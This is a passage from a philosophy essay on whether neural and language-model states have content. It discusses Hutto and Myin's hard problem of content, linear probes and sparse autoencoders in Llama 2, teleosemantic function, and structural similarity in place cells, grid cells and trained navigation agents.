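In the comments on Piccinini's post, Hutto wrote that he and Myin had not tried to give a knock-down argument against representationalism, and had never said that it needs a naturalistic theory of content. He said they meant the hard problem to make a "conditional point". If there is no developed theory of content, then representationalists have no argument that their explanations are ultimately superior, and enactivism remains a live option.

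Hutto and Myin (2014) raised the problem again in *Neural representations not needed*, a reply to the philosopher Matteo Colombo, who had argued that neural representations are especially useful in explaining how people comply with social norms. They replied that his plea had no positive substance. They complained of a continual confusion between what constitutes representation and what it explains, and of a failure to face the hard problem. They argued that representationalists who retreat to a weaker notion are left with neural representations that have either non-standard contents or no content, which makes the theory unfit for its purpose or empty. They added that appealing to established scientific practice or to the ability to manipulate neural states does not help.

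In his answer, *Neural Representationalism, the Hard Problem of Content, and Vitiated Verdicts* (2014), Colombo clarified the kind of representationalism he was defending and commented on the hard problem. Hutto and Myin are right about manipulation, but if ascribing content helps explain what people do, that is some reason to believe content exists, even before anyone can say what it consists in.

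To show that basic minds have no content, Hutto and Myin also need the premise that content adds nothing to explanations of what those minds do. They defend it by arguing that an animal's sensitivity to its surroundings, together with its history of selection, wholly accounts for its basic responses. In the comments on Piccinini's post, Myin made a related point about structural similarity. If a correspondence between inner and outer states has certain effects, it will have them whether or not it carries content, so leaving content out gives the same explanation "at a cheaper cost".

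Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, mentions Brooks's robot Herbert, whose task was to steal empty soda cans from offices, as a case of complex behaviour without any inner representation of the world. Piccinini objects that it is a non sequitur to infer from success with simple cases that most of cognition works this way. Hutto replies that such robots, if they count as having cognition, would at least show that cognition without content is possible.

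Matthen doubts that even the robots are free of content. One of Brooks's robots used sonar to avoid obstacles. It had a routine that halted it if something was straight ahead and another that computed a repulsive force to push it away from nearby objects. Matthen argues that an engineer could trace every number passing between the routines and still not understand what they were for without knowing that they kept the robot from hitting things. He takes this as a reason to say that the numbers have meaning. But the example supports Hutto and Myin almost as well, because they agree that a system's states can be directed at something. To explain why the routines are there, the engineer needs to know that they respond to obstacles, but perhaps not that they describe obstacles truly or falsely.

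The argument from the hard problem therefore supports at most the weak anti-representationalism that Raleigh accepts, which holds that content is optional in psychological explanation. It does not support the strong version, because someone may yet find behaviour that content explains but target-directedness does not.

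## Linear features as candidates for content

If any single state inside a network has content, a linear feature is a good candidate. A linear feature is a direction in activation space along which some property of the input varies, such as whether a passage is in French. Researchers can use simple arithmetic to measure an activation's component along that direction, remove it or increase it.

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that directions are a good way to describe what a network encodes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. They find support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

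### Reading, removing and adding a direction

Let h be an activation and w a direction, both lists of numbers of the same length. The score w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A linear probe turns the score into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here b is a constant that the probe learns, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If w has length 1, researchers can remove the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

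h′ = h − (w·h)w

To steer the network, they add a multiple of the direction, where α sets the strength of the push:

h′ = h + αw

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the French direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), and b = −2. A French passage produces h = (5, 2.5). Its score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5, so the probe gives a probability of σ(5 − 2) = σ(3), or about 95%, that the passage is French. Removing the direction leaves (5, 2.5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, −1.5), which has a score of 0, and the probability falls to σ(−2), or about 12%. Every passage would get the same 12% after the removal, so the probe could no longer distinguish the languages.

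An English passage with h = (1, 0.5) has a score of 1 and a probability of about 27%. Steering with α = 4 moves the activation to (3.4, 3.7), which raises the score to 5 and the probability to 95%. This change in the probe's output follows from the arithmetic alone, so to learn anything about the network, researchers have to run its remaining layers on the altered activation and see whether the network continues in French.

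Steering can also have side effects. If the direction (1, 0) tracks how formal the passage is, the same push raises the formality score from 1 to 3.4, because the two directions are not at right angles. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to keep features separate. But according to the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues also discuss, networks encode more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions can then be only nearly at right angles, so changing one feature slightly changes others.

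A probe can find only properties that researchers have thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels to find features. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a much longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero. It computes f = ReLU(Uh + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Vf + d. Training adjusts U, V, c and d to reduce the loss L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the sum of the entries in f, and λ sets the balance. Each column of V is a direction in the original network's activation space, and researchers usually name it after the inputs that make its entry in f large. A newer type, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries.

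### Places and dates in Llama 2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is an influential early study of linear features. Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets of names and headlines, including 39,585 places around the world and 28,389 newspaper headlines. They ran each entry through Llama 2, a family of language models Meta released that year, and recorded the activation at the end of the entry. They then trained linear probes to predict, from these activations, the latitude and longitude of each place and the date of each person, work or headline.

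They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² on new names was 0.911 for places around the world, 0.835 for the death years of historical figures, and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books. It was only 0.359 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. More flexible probes did little better, which suggests that most of the recoverable information was available linearly.

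Researchers could recover a rough map of the world from these models, even though the models had learned only from text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that, on theories that equate representing with carrying information, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. But covariation is not enough for content, and the probe may have contributed part of the map.

### What the probe may have learned for itself

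Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could produce something like a map of the world from a network that has no information about where countries are. Suppose the network has a separate feature for each country. The probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude from its training labels and place every city at its country's centre. The geographical information would then be in the probe rather than the network.

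To test this, they trained probes with one whole country left out, then used them to predict the positions of places in that country. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out, still far better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the network has its own layout of places and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into human coordinates.

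Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a more general check, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to assign words one of 45 part-of-speech labels, using activations from ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it wherever the word appeared. These random labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

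On the real task, a linear probe was right 97.2% of the time and a more flexible one 97.3%. On the control task, where the labels were arbitrary, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. Because the flexible probe could memorize arbitrary labels almost as well as it could learn real ones, its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

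Researchers now adapt these controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when inserted into another run. States early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions. The average gap was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

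### Curved and unstable features

Later work on the same data suggests that a single straight line is too simple a description. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) reanalysed the release dates with the smallest Llama 2 model, using a probe that finds any smooth function of the year that can be predicted linearly from the activations. The best-predicted function was very close to the year itself, consistent with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding. But the probe also found several others, and together these functions trace a curve through the activation space.

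The curve determines what later layers can easily extract. If the years lay along a straight line, a linear score could only rise or fall steadily from 1950 to 2020. On a curve, a score can peak in the 1970s and be low on either side. Modell found features that roughly separated the decades in this way, and others that picked out individual states in the data on American places. These findings are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, since each feature has its own direction, but no single direction contains everything the network encodes about dates.

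Modell then steered the model along the curve. To steer towards year z, he replaced an activation x with x + αφ(z), where φ(z) is the point on the curve for that year. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he tried every target year at each of the 32 layers and measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence about the release date with a year within two years of the target. Steering had some success, especially at layers 8 and 14, but had no effect from layer 20 onwards.

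Another difficulty is that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the random values from which its training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only these starting values. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a definitive list of those the model "truly" uses.

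Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be a single correct list of a network's features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level of description, and researchers could likewise divide a network in whatever way best serves their purpose. This is a sensible view of explanation, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that features have content independently of people's interests, because what a network's states are about should not depend on the random numbers in a researcher's tool.

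*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reduces the difficulty. The features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also reflected small groups of dimensions that did reappear but that each autoencoder divided up differently. A defender of content could therefore treat the stable features and these groups as the vehicles of content.

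### Harding's conditions and the release date

Harding turns all three conditions for representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) into tests that researchers can at least approximate. The Llama 2 experiments are relevant to the tests for information and use.

If a probe succeeds on new inputs, the activation meets the information condition. To test whether the network uses this information, researchers should alter the activation so that it carries less information about the property but the same information about everything else. Because no one knows exactly how the later layers read the activation, every successful probe that plausibly models how they do so must recover less information about the property after the change. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using the information.

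It is hard to remove one piece of information from a model without changing anything else. In one of Harding's examples, a model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". When researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, the preference disappears. But if removing it also scrambled the model's record of the sentence's grammar, the result does not show that the model was using the information about number.

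The linear feature for release date in the smallest Llama 2 model meets the information condition. A linear probe predicted the release dates of works outside its training data with an R² of 0.788. This result is hard to attribute to memorization, because Gurnee and Tegmark put all of each artist's works in either the training data or the test data.

The evidence that the model uses these features is less complete. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity correlated with release date at 0.77. They gave the model sentences about a famous song, film and book, each ending "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. This could change the predicted decade in all three cases. Modell's steering also changed the model's dates. These experiments show that the feature can affect the output, but not how much the model relies on it without intervention. Modell also used a strength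 of α = 100, whereas the date's contribution has a weight of 1 in his equation for an unaltered activation.

Gurnee and Tegmark came closer to Harding's test when they set the same neuron to zero and looked for the places in Wikipedia articles where the model's predictions worsened most. Two of the ten worst cases were dates. After "Carry On films (1958–19", for example, the correct next digit became about 40% as likely as before, assuming the usual logarithmic measure of error. Most of the others were titles of songs and albums. This would make sense if the model uses a work's period to narrow down the title, but also if the neuron is involved in writing about pop music more generally. The neuron is also only part of the date feature, so setting it to zero did not remove the information that a probe could recover. The model probably uses release dates, but no one has yet shown this by Harding's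 standard.

### Whether training gives a feature a function

Natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. Training could give a feature a function in a similar way. Each time the model processed a sentence that gave a song's release date, training adjusted the weights to make the correct year more likely. If encoding the date near the title reduced the error, training strengthened the weights that encoded it there, and the feature would then exist because it had helped the model predict the year.

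Selection needs a population of organisms that reproduce with variations, while training adjusts a single network by calculating in advance which small change would help. It is not obvious why this difference should matter. Dretske held that learning within an animal's lifetime can give its internal states functions, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose theory Harding discusses, counts a robust behaviour as a function if either selection or learning has stabilized it.

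Harding notes that functions are in one respect easier to identify in networks than in animals, because engineers write down exactly what training rewards. But a modern language model goes through several stages of training with different goals, and people use it for tasks that no stage directly rewarded. It is also unclear whether what a model learns within a single prompt should count in determining its functions. Functions are easier to identify in the base Llama 2 models, since their training rewarded them for predicting the next piece of text.

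#### A copy produced by chance

If function depends on history, two identical networks could differ in content. Suppose a computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match every weight of a trained Llama 2 model. An ordinary download of the model would inherit its functions from the original, because its weights result from the same training, but the chance copy has no such history. Yet both networks would give the same output for any given input and the same result under every probe and intervention.

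The case is a version of Donald Davidson's "Swampman", in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of a human being. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman would at first have no settled content, but thinks he would acquire it as he learned from feedback and some of his behaviour became stable. This reply works less well for the copied network, because its weights stay fixed during use and it would not learn from success and failure in the same way. It might still gain functions indirectly if people kept it because it worked and deleted other random files that did not.

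The definition in *Representation in large language models* avoids this result because its conditions concern what a state carries and does, not its history, so the copy could meet them as soon as it existed. But training can then no longer supply the standard by which the copy's states are correct or incorrect, so something else must.

I think the case does less damage to historical theories than it first seems to. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not legal tender, and few people find it strange that history makes the difference. But the case does limit what content can explain. The copy predicts text as well as the original, so if content depends on training, it can explain why the original has its date feature, but not how the feature works. The case also applies to Hutto and Myin, who base target-directedness on history. They would have to say that the copy's states are not directed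 at anything.

#### A feature that the network never uses

Training can also produce features that have no function. Suppose a probe can detect from a late layer whether a song's title contains the letter "k", but no later calculation depends on this. The feature is like the heart's thumping sound, which is a product of evolution but is not what hearts are for. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a map of Toronto that carries information about the ink available at the printer's factory. The map does not represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to get around.

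An unused feature therefore meets Harding's information condition but fails the use condition. It also shows that being a product of training is not enough to give a feature a function, because training must have preserved the feature for something it did. A harder case is a feature that helped early in training but fell out of use when the network learned a better method, much as eyes fell out of use in fish that moved into dark caves. Researchers could look for such features by removing them from copies of the network saved at different stages of training and checking whether the error rises.

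### What use and function leave open

Suppose the network uses its date feature and training gave that feature a function. It is still unclear what would make the feature accurate or inaccurate. If a song came out in 1975 but most websites list it as 1974, a model trained on those websites will probably encode 1974. That is inaccurate if the feature's content is the release date, but accurate if its content is the date people usually give. Training rewards the network for encoding 1974 in either case.

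This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and in one way it is harder to solve for the network than for the frog. The frog's success depends on real flies, because snapping at a pellet gets it no food, whereas the network's success in training depended only on matching the text. A defender of content can reply that texts mostly give the same release dates because the songs came out on those dates, so the actual dates partly explain why the feature was useful. This is a reason to prefer the first description, though it is weakest in cases like this one, where the text is wrong.

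The largest model may also lack a single feature for release dates and instead encode the dates of songs, films and books in partly separate ways. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole type of work, such as books, the model's error on that type rose from 0.159 to 0.271. For historical figures, leaving out a whole type of person made no difference.

Even if everyone agreed that the feature's function is to track the date of release, Hutto and Myin would say that a feature that fails to do so is only a poor guide to the next word. They can accept that training tuned the feature to release dates, which would make it target-directed. To solve the hard problem, their opponents must still explain why a feature that encodes the wrong year is false as well as unhelpful.

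## Structural similarity in place cells, grid cells and navigation networks

A linear feature tracks a single property, such as a song's release date. Many philosophers who believe that brains contain representations focus instead on how many states relate to one another. A street map shows where a library is by the position of its symbol relative to the others, and a brain or a network might represent a place in the same way. On this view, content depends on structural similarity. This seems to provide a measure of accuracy, which covariation could not, because a map can resemble a city more or less closely and it is natural to treat closer resemblance as greater accuracy.

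Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, builds on a definition by the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. A vehicle V is structurally similar to a target T if and only if:

1. some parts of V map one-to-one onto some parts of T; and
2. there is one relation R among those parts of V, and one relation G among those parts of T, such that whenever R(a, b) holds in V, G holds between the parts of T that correspond to a and b.

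For a street map, R might be "is printed above" and G "is north of". Where the relations come in degrees, as distances do, we can also require the order to match, so that larger values on one side always go with larger (or always with smaller) values on the other.

### Four cells and four places

Suppose a rat lives in a box measuring 60 by 80 centimetres, with its nest, food, water and a door at the four corners. These are the distances between them in centimetres:

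| | Nest | Food | Water | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nest** | – | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| **Food** | 80 | – | 60 | 100 |
| **Water** | 100 | 60 | – | 80 |
| **Door** | 60 | 100 | 80 | – |

An experimenter records four cells in the rat's brain and counts how often each pair fires together, as a percentage of the moments sampled:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cell 1** | – | 20 | 10 | 30 |
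| **Cell 2** | 20 | – | 30 | 10 |
| **Cell 3** | 10 | 30 | – | 20 |
| **Cell 4** | 30 | 10 | 20 | – |

If cells 1 to 4 stand for the nest, food, water and door in that order, the match is perfect. Pairs of cells that fire together 30% of the time correspond to places 60 centimetres apart, those at 20% to places 80 centimetres apart, and those at 10% to places 100 centimetres apart.

But the percentages fit equally well if cell 1 stands for the food, cell 2 for the nest, cell 3 for the door and cell 4 for the water. Cells 1 and 3 then correspond to the food and the door, which are also 100 centimetres apart, and every other pair fits too. Of the 24 ways to pair the four cells with the four places, four fit perfectly. The same percentages also fit the corners of any other rectangle with these proportions, such as a car park measuring 60 by 80 metres.

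Segundo-Ortin and Hutto argue in *Similarity-Based Cognition* that structural similarity alone does not determine what a map represents. Their example is a map of Sydney that also happens to match the layout of New York. If similarity were enough, the map would represent both cities. Sydney would also represent the map, because similarity is symmetric.

The experimenter can break the tie by noticing that cell 1 fires when the rat is in its nest. But this relies on covariation again, and most parties to the debate agree that covariation is not enough for content. Defenders of structural similarity usually appeal instead to how the animal uses the structure.

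### Similarities that do some work

The standard account, which Facchin takes from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, adds three conditions to structural similarity. The similarity must guide the system's actions towards the target. It must be able to do so even when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, as when someone in Buenos Aires uses a map of Tokyo to plan a trip. The system must be able to detect errors in the map, for example by noticing that the map keeps leading to the wrong place.

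The condition on action requires success to depend on the similarity. Other things being equal, the more closely the vehicle resembles the target, the more likely the system should be to succeed. Suppose the experimenter rewires the four cells so that cells 2 and 3 swap their patterns of co-activation. If the hungry rat now heads for the water, its earlier success depended on the similarity. If it still goes straight to the food, it wasn't using the similarity, even though the similarity existed.

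Some of the best-known maps in the brain may fail this test. The part of the cortex that responds to touch is laid out roughly like the body. Facchin argues that moving these neurons around while keeping all their connections would not change behaviour. He also cites Hartmann and colleagues (2016), who wired infrared sensors to this area in rats. In some rats the wiring followed the body layout, with the front sensor connected to the region for the head, and in others it did not. All the rats learned to discriminate infrared lights with a high success rate, although the first group learned faster. This suggests that the layout has some effect, but that the rats' eventual success did not depend on it.

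Use also helps to choose between rival mappings. It rules out the car park because the rat never acts on it, and it rules out the mirror-image mapping if activity in cell 2 sends a hungry rat to the food. Ramsey proposes instead that a structure is about whatever caused it to take its shape, such as the maze that the rat was learning. Either proposal could settle which place a cell corresponds to, but neither yet explains why the correspondence should count as a description that could be false.

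### Ramsey's job description challenge

In 2007, the philosopher William Ramsey asked what a state has to do to count as a representation. As Segundo-Ortin and Hutto present his job description challenge, a state must have content and do its work because of that content. A dictionary propping open a door has content, but it holds the door open because of its weight. Likewise, if a brain state had content but all its effects came from its electrical properties, we could explain everything it does by treating it as one link in a causal chain.

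Defenders of structural similarity think they can meet both demands. A vehicle can mirror its target more or less well, so they say it has accuracy conditions, and therefore content. The physical arrangement that makes it similar to the target also makes the animal succeed or fail, so for O'Brien and Opie the properties that fix the content also drive behaviour. Ramsey expects structural representations to be an essential part of the best computational theories of cognition.

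The argument depends heavily on its opening step, which treats a close match as accuracy rather than fit. A shoe can match a foot more or less closely, and how well someone walks depends on the match, but few people would call a tight shoe inaccurate. Defenders therefore need a reason to accept this step, and they often look for one in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation.

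### Place cells, grid cells and sweeps

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fired only, or mostly, when the rat was in a particular part of a platform and facing a particular way. Researchers later found that the co-activation patterns of these neurons, called place cells, mirror the distances between places, much as in the four-cell example. Many neuroscientists think this correspondence helps rats find shortcuts to food and get around in complete darkness.

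As an animal crosses a floor, each grid cell in the nearby entorhinal cortex fires at many points, which form a repeating hexagonal pattern. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain that grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in a module share the same pattern, but each cell's pattern is shifted relative to the others. Different modules have different patterns, and a rodent has only a handful of modules.

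Dorrell and Whittington argue that this arrangement suits path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next cell to fire should be the one whose pattern lies one step further north. The same rule works everywhere on the floor. A single module can't distinguish places where its pattern repeats, but several modules together can, much as "a Tuesday" and "the 14th" together narrow down a date.

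Researchers have a good idea of how the brain could carry out this rule. Some cells fire in a grid pattern and also respond to the direction of travel. In the leading model, each ordinary grid cell excites direction-sensitive cells with the same pattern, and these excite the grid cell whose pattern is shifted one step in that direction. Vollan and colleagues estimated the connections from the timing of the cells' firing and found that they match this shifted arrangement.

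Damage to the entorhinal region impairs path integration. In a more targeted experiment, Gil and colleagues removed a type of receptor from the area, which disrupted the grid cells but spared other cells that respond to location. The animals became worse at path integration. This is fairly strong evidence that success depends on the structure, as the action condition requires.

The best evidence for the condition about absent targets comes from place cells that fire for locations ahead of the animal. Johnson and Redish (2007) trained rats in mazes where they had to choose between two return paths. After a wrong turn, the rat had to run about three metres before it could choose again. Rats often paused at the choice point, and during these pauses place cells for locations along one path fired in sequence, followed by those for the other path. These sequences, or sweeps, did not depend on which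 way the rat was facing.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded place cells in rats in an open arena two metres square with 36 marked locations. The rats alternated between searching for food at random locations and returning to a "home" location that changed every day. Just before a rat set off, its place cells fired in a sequence that predicted the path it would take. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) think the rat's brain manipulates an internal map to plan a route. Shea (2018) also takes such recordings to suggest that rats use this activity for planning.

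### Tides, thermometers and consulting a map

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that place cells mirror the environment and that this similarity may help explain how rats find their way, but they deny that it gives the cells content. The height of the tide varies systematically with the position of the Moon, and the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature of a room. People can use either one to make true or false claims, but that doesn't make the water or the mercury itself true or false. The same goes for the tree rings in Hutto and Myin's earlier example.

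A defender can reply that tides are a poor comparison, because a rat's survival may depend on its place cells, whereas the sea does not use its height to find the Moon. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski build this difference into their account: a structural similarity counts as a representation only if it causally explains why a system succeeds and its absence explains why the system fails. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto discuss a creature that relies on such a similarity and agree that the similarity explains its success. They still see no reason to posit content, since a similarity can have effects without describing anything.

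Thermostats are a better comparison than tides, because the bend of a thermostat's metal strip mirrors the room's temperature and also switches the heating on and off. O'Brien accepts that this similarity gives the strip content. Gładziejewski's conditions can exclude the strip, because it responds only to the present temperature and cannot guide anything when its target is absent. The sweeps give the rat a stronger claim to content than the thermostat has, but Hutto and Myin can still ask why guidance in the target's absence should count as describing the target.

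Jonny Lee (2018) also defends content, by appealing to error correction. If a system adjusts its behaviour when an internal structure doesn't match the world, Lee thinks we have reason to speak of error and therefore of content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto answer with a machine that has a set of keys, only one of which opens a lock. When a key won't turn, the machine tries another until one works, but no part of it represents a key as the wrong one. The example works well against the general claim that correcting a mismatch requires content. It is less like the rat at the choice point, because the machine tests its keys in the real lock, while the rat seems to go through both routes before taking either.

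Segundo-Ortin and Hutto doubt that the rat does this. Their objection is mainly to philosophers who would give up content but still call place cells representations because the brain uses them as a map. Map users compare routes and choose one. For the sweeps to be used this way, other brain areas would have to evaluate them as stand-ins for the real routes. Johnson and Redish themselves wrote that sweeps are not enough for considering future possibilities, and that the brain would also need mechanisms to evaluate them and turn them into behaviour. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto find it unclear whether, where or how this evaluation takes place. They prefer the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's suggestion that a sweep is the early part of the action itself, just as a tennis player's backswing is part of the stroke.

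Gallagher's suggestion fits Pfeiffer and Foster's results, in which the sequence matched the journey that followed. It fits the choice point less easily, because the rat's cells sweep along both paths and the rat then takes only one. An enactivist could describe the sweeps as the beginnings of two competing actions, but that is harder to distinguish from considering two options. Ramsey thinks that regarding place cells as working like a map is both natural and useful for explanation. Useful experiments would change or block particular sweeps and test whether the rat's choice changes as expected from the altered route. Even a clear positive result would not affect the argument about tides, because it would show that the rat uses the sweeps but not that they can be false.

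### Whether the brain contains suitable vehicles

Facchin takes a more empirical approach. If structural representations are working parts of the brain, neuroscientists should be able to find vehicles that satisfy Gładziejewski's conditions. He argues that they have found none in single neurons, maps in the cortex or whole sets of activity patterns.

Facchin sees no principled way to divide a single neuron's response into parts that could map onto parts of a target. Place cells seem more promising because the relevant relation is one cell's tendency to activate another, which can affect behaviour in a way that a neuron's position cannot. But place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. If the same cell corresponds to both a corner of a box and the smell of cheese, the mapping is no longer one-to-one, and he thinks this is the norm in the brain.

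One reply is that context removes the ambiguity. A cell that responds to places and smells can still pick out one place in a box where the smell never changes. Facchin thinks this works only while the animal deals with its present surroundings. When it plans a journey somewhere else, those surroundings can't determine what its cells stand for.

Another reply, suggested by grid cells, is to look for the mapping in patterns of activity across many cells. Although each grid cell corresponds to many places, the combined activity of several modules can correspond to just one. Facchin objects that a region of the brain can produce only one overall pattern at a time, so the patterns for the nest and the food never exist together and can't be parts of one vehicle. They form only a set, which is too abstract to be part of a mechanism.

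This objection also applies to some findings about language models. Gurnee and Tegmark recovered a map of the world from Llama 2's activations, but they ran the model separately on each place name, so no single activation contained the whole map. However, the parts of a map may not all need to exist at once. The frames of a film appear one after another, and their order can still show the order of events. Shea defines a structural representation as a collection of representations whose relations also represent something, and Facchin allows that similarity across a whole set of patterns might help to give each pattern its content. His argument therefore counts mainly against the view that the map is a physical component of the brain, and much less against content in general.

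### Grid-like units in trained networks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and repeat its training as often as they like. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out its position in a virtual environment, using mainly signals about its own movement. DeepMind (2018) reported that some of its units developed patterns strikingly similar to those of grid cells in foraging animals. The team then built the network into a larger agent that learned to find goals in mazes. According to Quanta Magazine (2018), the agent did far better than systems without grid units. When opening a closed door created a shortcut, the agent took it.

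This comparison shows that the added network was useful, but it doesn't by itself isolate the contribution of the hexagonal pattern, because a network that tracks position would probably help an agent whatever pattern its units had. It is also uncertain how grid-like the units were. Sorscher and colleagues later argued that the units' patterns could not be distinguished from smoothed random noise. They reported clearer hexagonal patterns from networks that did not allow negative activity and had a different training target.

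Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how much these results depend on such design choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position from velocity, varying the type of network, the training method and the format of the position output. They counted a network as successful at tracking if its average error was below 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres square. Their standard for grid cells was lenient, counting a network as possibly having them if even one unit had a high enough score. Most networks learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like units.

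Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks that had to give plain coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did those whose output units each had to respond most strongly at one location and more weakly further away. Grids appeared only when each output unit also had to be suppressed in a ring around its preferred location, a target that favours patterns repeating at a particular spacing. Real place cells have no such ring. The width of the target also determined the spacing of the grid, and almost every network produced only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had, in effect, built the grids into the task.

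A follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), suggested that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington are more optimistic. They point out that the need for finely tuned settings is not a decisive objection, since the brain could have those settings. They agree, however, that the unrealistic target is a serious problem. They also describe later networks that produced several modules after training for path integration and for a code that keeps positions distinct while limiting the network's activity. They conclude that these pressures together explain most features of grid cells.

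This dispute is mainly about why brains have grid cells, but whether the networks use their grids matters more for the debate about representation. Dorrell and Whittington report that in two studies, by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues, networks could carry out path integration without their grid cells, using other units that respond in parallel bands across the floor. Each group of these units tracks movement along one direction, so the network splits two-dimensional movement into two simpler problems. The training target then encourages the network to form grids from the bands.

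Disrupting grid cells in animals impairs path integration, but these networks have a very similar pattern and do not depend on it to track position. Someone who compared only the patterns would conclude that both had the same map. A grid-like pattern is also not always a sign of navigation. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) report grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space.

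Defenders of structural similarity can still appeal to the bands, since their activity mirrors position and the network uses it. But any network that starts from a known position, receives only velocities and reliably outputs where it is must have some internal state that varies with position. Structural similarity is therefore almost unavoidable in a successful network. This makes it weak evidence against Hutto and Myin, who would expect a system to become attuned to its position if training rewarded this.

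### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A stronger case comes from agents that had to learn about their surroundings but were not trained to report anything about them. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents had no vision or touch. At each step, an agent received only its goal, its position and the direction it was facing, and could move forward, turn or stop. Its memory was a list of numbers that the network updated at each step, with no built-in map.

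The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never encountered. Their path efficiency, which compares successful paths with the shortest possible ones and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. A simple program that headed for the goal and followed any wall in its way had a path efficiency of only 46%, even with perfect advice about whether to turn left or right.

When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agents' memory to the current step, the agents almost always failed. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps. The agents also had no collision sensor, but a linear probe of their memory predicted whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy. Ten of the memory's 3,072 units were enough to reach 96% accuracy.

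In the most revealing experiment, one agent travelled from a start to a goal, and a second agent then began the same journey with the first agent's final memory. The second agent had learned in other houses how to use such memories. It cut out detours that the first agent had made, and its efficiency was 85.0%. Efficiency was about 13 percentage points lower when the second agent began with an empty memory or with one from an untrained network that had followed the same path. The first agent's memory was just as useful for the journey from the goal back to the start, which would be surprising if it contained only a list of moves to repeat.

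Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan of the walkable area from an agent's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area that was walkable in both the plan and the real layout by the area that was walkable in either. The average score was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained agent's. Some of the detail came from the decoder, which had learned what houses are usually like. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor.

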